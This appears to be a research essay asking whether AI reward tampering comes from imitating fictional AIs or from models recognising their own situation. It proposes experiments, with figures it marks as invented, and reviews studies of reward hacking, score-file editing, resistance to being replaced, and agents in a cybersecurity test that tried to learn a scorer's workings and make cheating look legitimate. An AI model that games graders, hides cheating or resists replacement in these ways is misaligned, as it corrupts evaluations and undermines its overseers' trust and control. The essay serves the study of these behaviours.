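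1. In cases of mimicry, the visible trait is not normally enough to infer the trait it usually indicates.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness.
3. In those systems, the signs that indicate consciousness in humans are not enough to infer it.

The second step relies on the fact that pretraining rewards a model only for matching human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that a purely pretrained model would respond differently if the texts had been different, even in the same world, and would respond as it does now if the world had been different but the texts the same. A sceptic can apply their argument about consciousness to self-location. People who know their own situation wrote much of the corpus, so a model that talks knowledgeably about "my scorer" may only be matching how such people write.

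This weakens the inference to self-location but doesn't show that self-location is absent. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may have the real trait. A butterfly that mimics a toxic species, for example, might itself be toxic if making a toxic chemical were the easiest way to get the right colours. They also accept that post-training can reward models for correct answers and successful actions, which makes the models less purely mimics, but they think the core of what current models do still comes from pretraining. A coding agent also responds to the files it reads as it works, which vary with its machine.

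*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion about consciousness. It argues that, by definition, a perfect mimic passes every test based on interaction, so anyone who treats it differently from a person must be relying on something outside the interaction. The same reasoning seems to apply to a perfect portrayal of a self-locating AI.

But self-location differs from consciousness because a model can't reliably imitate it without doing it. Something could perhaps behave exactly like a conscious being and feel nothing. An actor can play a chess champion in a film by moving the pieces as the script directs, but has to be able to play chess to beat all comers in the role. Similarly, a model that reliably portrays an agent identifying its own scorer, on machines that no story describes, has to identify the scorer.

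The equivalence view is therefore right about a perfect portrayal, but people who blamed stories had a different explanation in mind, namely that the agent edits the file because AIs do so in the texts it learned from. Some of this explanation's predictions about what will happen when the texts or the machine change differ from those of self-location.

Shanahan and colleagues think behaviour can show which part a model is playing. A model that is making things up will give very different answers when someone regenerates its reply many times, while one playing an honest but misinformed character will keep giving much the same answer. A model playing a dishonest car dealer will change its story to suit what each buyer knows, giving a false age to a buyer who knows only the car's mileage and a false mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

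### Changing the stories and the scoring separately

A two-by-two test would vary what the model has read and how its machine computes the score. A researcher could further train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on stories in which AIs seize their own reward and the other on matching stories in which they leave it alone. Both copies would then get the same post-training.

The researcher would also prepare two machines, each with a file called score.py and a settings file that specifies which program computes the score. That program is score.py on one machine and tally on the other, where score.py is an unused leftover. The agent can read and edit every file.

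The table gives the percentage of runs in which someone might expect an edit to score.py under each explanation. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Tampering stories, score.py counts | Tampering stories, score.py is a leftover | Other stories, score.py counts | Other stories, score.py is a leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trope imitation | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-location | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
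| Mixed: motive from a story, means from knowledge | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Habit of editing files with such names | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the mixed case, neither the motive from the stories nor the knowledge of the machine is enough alone. A statistician would look for this in the interaction between the two changes,

$$I=(p_{11}-p_{10})-(p_{01}-p_{00})$$

where *p* is the rate of edits, the first subscript is 1 for the copy that read tampering stories, and the second is 1 on the machine where score.py counts. With the invented numbers, *I* is 35 points for the mixed explanation and zero for the other three.

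A large interaction would still leave it unclear what the stories had contributed. An agent that already wanted a high score might have learned from them only that a scorer can be edited. The researcher could check this by giving the other copy a dry technical note saying that agents can edit scoring files. If that copy then tampered as often as the first, it had already had the motive and lacked only the idea.

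Three smaller changes would help to separate the explanations:

- **Story cues.** The prompt could describe a lonely computer and a careless engineer while the scoring stayed the same. Trope imitation predicts more tampering. Self-location predicts no change, and the mixed explanation predicts more tampering but only with files that count.
- **Unfamiliar scoring methods.** The score could depend on something no novelist has thought of, such as the number of blank lines in a log. A trope gives the agent little to copy here, so tampering should become rarer or hit the wrong target. An agent that has worked out how its machine scores it should tamper about as often as before, whether its motive came from a story or not.
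- **Edits that would not raise the score.** If the agent already has full marks, or the file is a leftover, a trope still calls for the edit. An agent that edits only to raise its own score has no reason to bother, unless it is mistaken about how the scoring works.

One evaluation resembles the second of these changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, late in reinforcement learning, that was asked for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A story is unlikely to have taught it to do this. However, the model may have treated the metadata as an instruction that outranked the user's, which would require no view about its own situation.

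The full test would be hard to run cleanly. Removing the old stories from a corpus tends to remove the facts too, as happened when Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI. Adding stories avoids this problem, but both copies were already pretrained on *2001*, so the comparison measures the effect of more stories rather than the effect of having any. The agent might also treat a machine with a leftover scoring file as a test.

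### One run of the test, with invented numbers

Suppose someone thinks trope imitation has a 50 per cent chance of explaining the coding agent's tampering, self-location 20 per cent and the mixed explanation 30 per cent. All the figures in this example are invented. The agent then runs once on the machine where score.py is a leftover. It reads the settings, leaves score.py alone and edits tally.

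An agent following a trope might do this 5 per cent of the time, since a file with an odd name and no place in any story is an unlikely target. Under each of the other two explanations, it might do so 40 per cent of the time. Bayes's rule gives the new probability of trope imitation:

$$P(\text{trope}\mid\text{edit})=\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.2\times0.4+0.3\times0.4}=\frac{0.025}{0.225}\approx0.11$$

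After the run, the probability of trope imitation falls from 50 per cent to 11, while self-location rises to about 36 per cent and the mixed explanation to about 53. The odds between self-location and the mixed explanation are still 2 to 3, because the edit was equally likely under both. The researcher would have to change the stories to tell those two apart.

The result also depends on how vague the trope is, because a vaguer trope predicts less and the same run is weaker evidence against it. If a model imitating fictional AIs would find and edit the tally 20 per cent of the time, the probability of trope imitation after the run is 33 per cent.

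The equivalence view appears here as a fourth hypothesis, that the model is flawlessly portraying a self-locating AI. By definition, every possible observation is as probable under this hypothesis as under self-location, so no number of runs could change the odds between them. But the edit was unlikely under the ordinary story-based explanation, so it counts against that explanation when it happens.

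### Documents about AIs and documents about scoring

Researchers have already tried parts of this design by planting documents, some about how AIs behave and others about how scoring works. Trope imitation mainly predicts that the documents about AIs will affect a model's behavior, while self-location predicts that an agent will use the ones about scoring.

In an early experiment, Berglund and colleagues (*Taken out of Context*, 2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies, but a model prompted to act as Pangolin could answer in German if it had been trained on many rewordings of the description. A statement about an AI can therefore change a model's behaviour if the model applies it to the role it is playing.

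*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to cheating. One set of invented documents described Claude as driven to maximise reward and prone to reward hacking, and another described a Claude that never reward hacked. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set and gave them tasks that invited cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone.

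In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after the first set of documents and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 per cent after the second. A version of Claude Haiku changed in much the same way, rising from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and falling from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent after the second. The pattern had exceptions, including one fairly large model in which the documents about cheating produced no increase.

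In the experiment closest to reward tampering, the model saw the code that would grade its Python program, with comments pointing out that a submission could overwrite the test. After light training in answer format, the Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude tried this in 0.09 per cent of cases, against 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither set of documents. The first model succeeded in 0.03 per cent of cases, and the other models never did. The documents therefore made tampering more common, but it remained very rare.

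More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero. AI Futures Project reports an expert's suggestion that documents like these have an unusual advantage because they name a specific model, which a later model might recognise as itself. If so, the effect depends partly on self-classification, and a novel about an unnamed machine would probably have a weaker effect.

In another experiment, however, the documents had a delayed effect. Hu and colleagues gave some models ordinary assistant training, which left hardly any reward-seeking, and then reinforcement learning in a toy setting that encouraged cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude showed much more reward-seeking than the rest. This roughly fits the mixed explanation, in which a description makes a motive easier to learn and rewards bring it out.

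The two sets did not completely separate behaviour from scoring, because some documents about the honest Claude argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Models trained on them reasoned about reward slightly more often, but cheated less.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing invented biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers also trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it then exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents. No familiar story has an AI add chocolate to a recipe to raise its score, so the model must have used information about the scoring to work out what to do. Its tendency to exploit the biases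 came at least partly from the researchers' training.

Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 removed that last complication, since nobody trained their o3 copies to exploit the planted facts. Besides the honesty tests, they used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to write a loop in a long or a compact form. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards the compact form while a rival authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the long one. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

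$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where *f* is the compact form, *G* is what the grader rewards and *D* is what the other authority prefers. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The rival authority is there because a model told only that graders like compact code might conclude that users like it too.

Like the effect on honesty, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed comparatively small. In a separate check, the average gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack and 33 for the unmodified model. These results are better evidence for self-location than anything Hu and colleagues found, because the documents contained a fact about scoring and the model had to work out what to do with it. But Højmark and colleagues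 changed only what the models believed about the grader, not the process that actually scored them.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, changed the rewards themselves, training a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. The model became willing to tamper with its own reward function. In tests where it could see no clear grader and no way to benefit from misbehaving, it appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself.

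This training added no new stories, so the change in the model came from the rewards. Its misbehaviour is also a poor match for that of rogue AIs in fiction. HAL and the Terminator fight for their own survival, and a model that had taken on such a character should have shown some sign of doing the same. Still, the stories already in its training data might have made reward-chasing easier to learn. Testing that would require repeating the reward training on a model trained without them.

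### Swapping the role in the prompt

A test of self-preservation from 2026 seems at first to vary a model's situation directly. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace one AI system with another that does slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were identical both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it had that role and replacing it when it had the other:

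$$\text{SPR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\phi_i(R_d)=d \text{ and } \phi_i(R_c)=c\}$$

Here *N* is the number of scenarios, and φ<sub>i</sub> is the model's choice in scenario *i*. *R<sub>d</sub>* and *R<sub>c</sub>* are the roles of deployed system and candidate. The choice *d* is to keep the deployed system, and *c* is to install the candidate. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

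The rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It reached 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 but was only 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the system in use, many models cited switching costs that the scenario never mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models for a verdict with no role assigned. The models' choices as the replacement consistently matched that verdict, but their choices as the system in use often did not, so most of the bias came from resisting replacement.

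But only the prompt changed. Nobody is about to replace or install the Qwen model, whether the prompt calls it the deployed system or the candidate. The test therefore varies the assigned role and keeps the model's real situation fixed, whereas a test for grounding would do the reverse. A student in a debating competition will also defend whichever side the organisers assign, and this reveals little about the student's own stake in the matter.

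Role-play easily explains the results. Self-location could explain them too, if the models falsely believed what the prompt told them about themselves. Some of the variations fit either account. When the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, one Qwen model's rate fell from 33 to 17 per cent. A model that cared about its own continuation might be less worried about being replaced by such a system, but so might a fictional character whose replacement was a relative.

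In one variant, Migliarini and colleagues told each model its real name and used real benchmark results, though the replacement decision was still hypothetical. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time. Swapping the names, so that Gemini answered as Claude and Claude as Gemini, would be more informative. If the preference followed the name, as it did when Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o it was Gemini, the prompt would explain it.

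Low rates are also ambiguous. Under its own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any challenger, including some with lower reported scores, so its consistency may come from deference rather than from weighing the evidence. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures what models choose under constraint, not why they choose it.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

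The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were many agents working together during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary under the same title that this was the most common reason the agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining in.

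Fiction has many machines that fight their makers, but few that go to such lengths to learn how a benchmark scores their answers. This goal fits self-location better than the wireheading trope, because details about a scorer are most useful to an agent that believes its own work is being scored.

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is more revealing. Many had worked out the expected answer without solving the task as intended. They had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer. Instead, they put a great deal of effort into making their cheating look legitimate.

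Here the agents were wrong about how they were being scored, and they acted on what they believed. A simple habit of submitting whatever passes would not produce this behavior, and neither would a story that calls for tampering regardless of what the scorer does. The agents were applying a technical description to their own case. But that part of their belief was ungrounded, since they would presumably have believed the same thing if OpenAI had been using the check.

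The agents may have had better grounds for another belief, that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. They wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the whole record could have read that too. METR isn't sure why. One of its suggestions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned from reinforcement that scorers ignore it. If so, the way they were actually scored in training shaped what they expected of this scorer. They might equally have got the idea from the benchmark's paper or from general knowledge.

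Some of the agents' behavior fits a calculating reward-seeker less well. A few agents correctly concluded that the scorer would not rely on local records, but edited them anyway in case it helped. The edit was unlikely to raise the score, though it had almost no downside for them. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt to get information for the group. Many of these had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up less than it seems. METR also found a general inclination to help "peers". That could come from stories about loyal comrades, from training, or from an "I" that covers more than one running instance.

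METR's evidence is mostly messages and reasoning from a single episode, and other AI models did much of the reading. Nobody varied the stories the agents had learned, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, so it could not run the obvious follow-up test of giving the agents a correct description of the scorer and seeing whether they simply submitted the answer.
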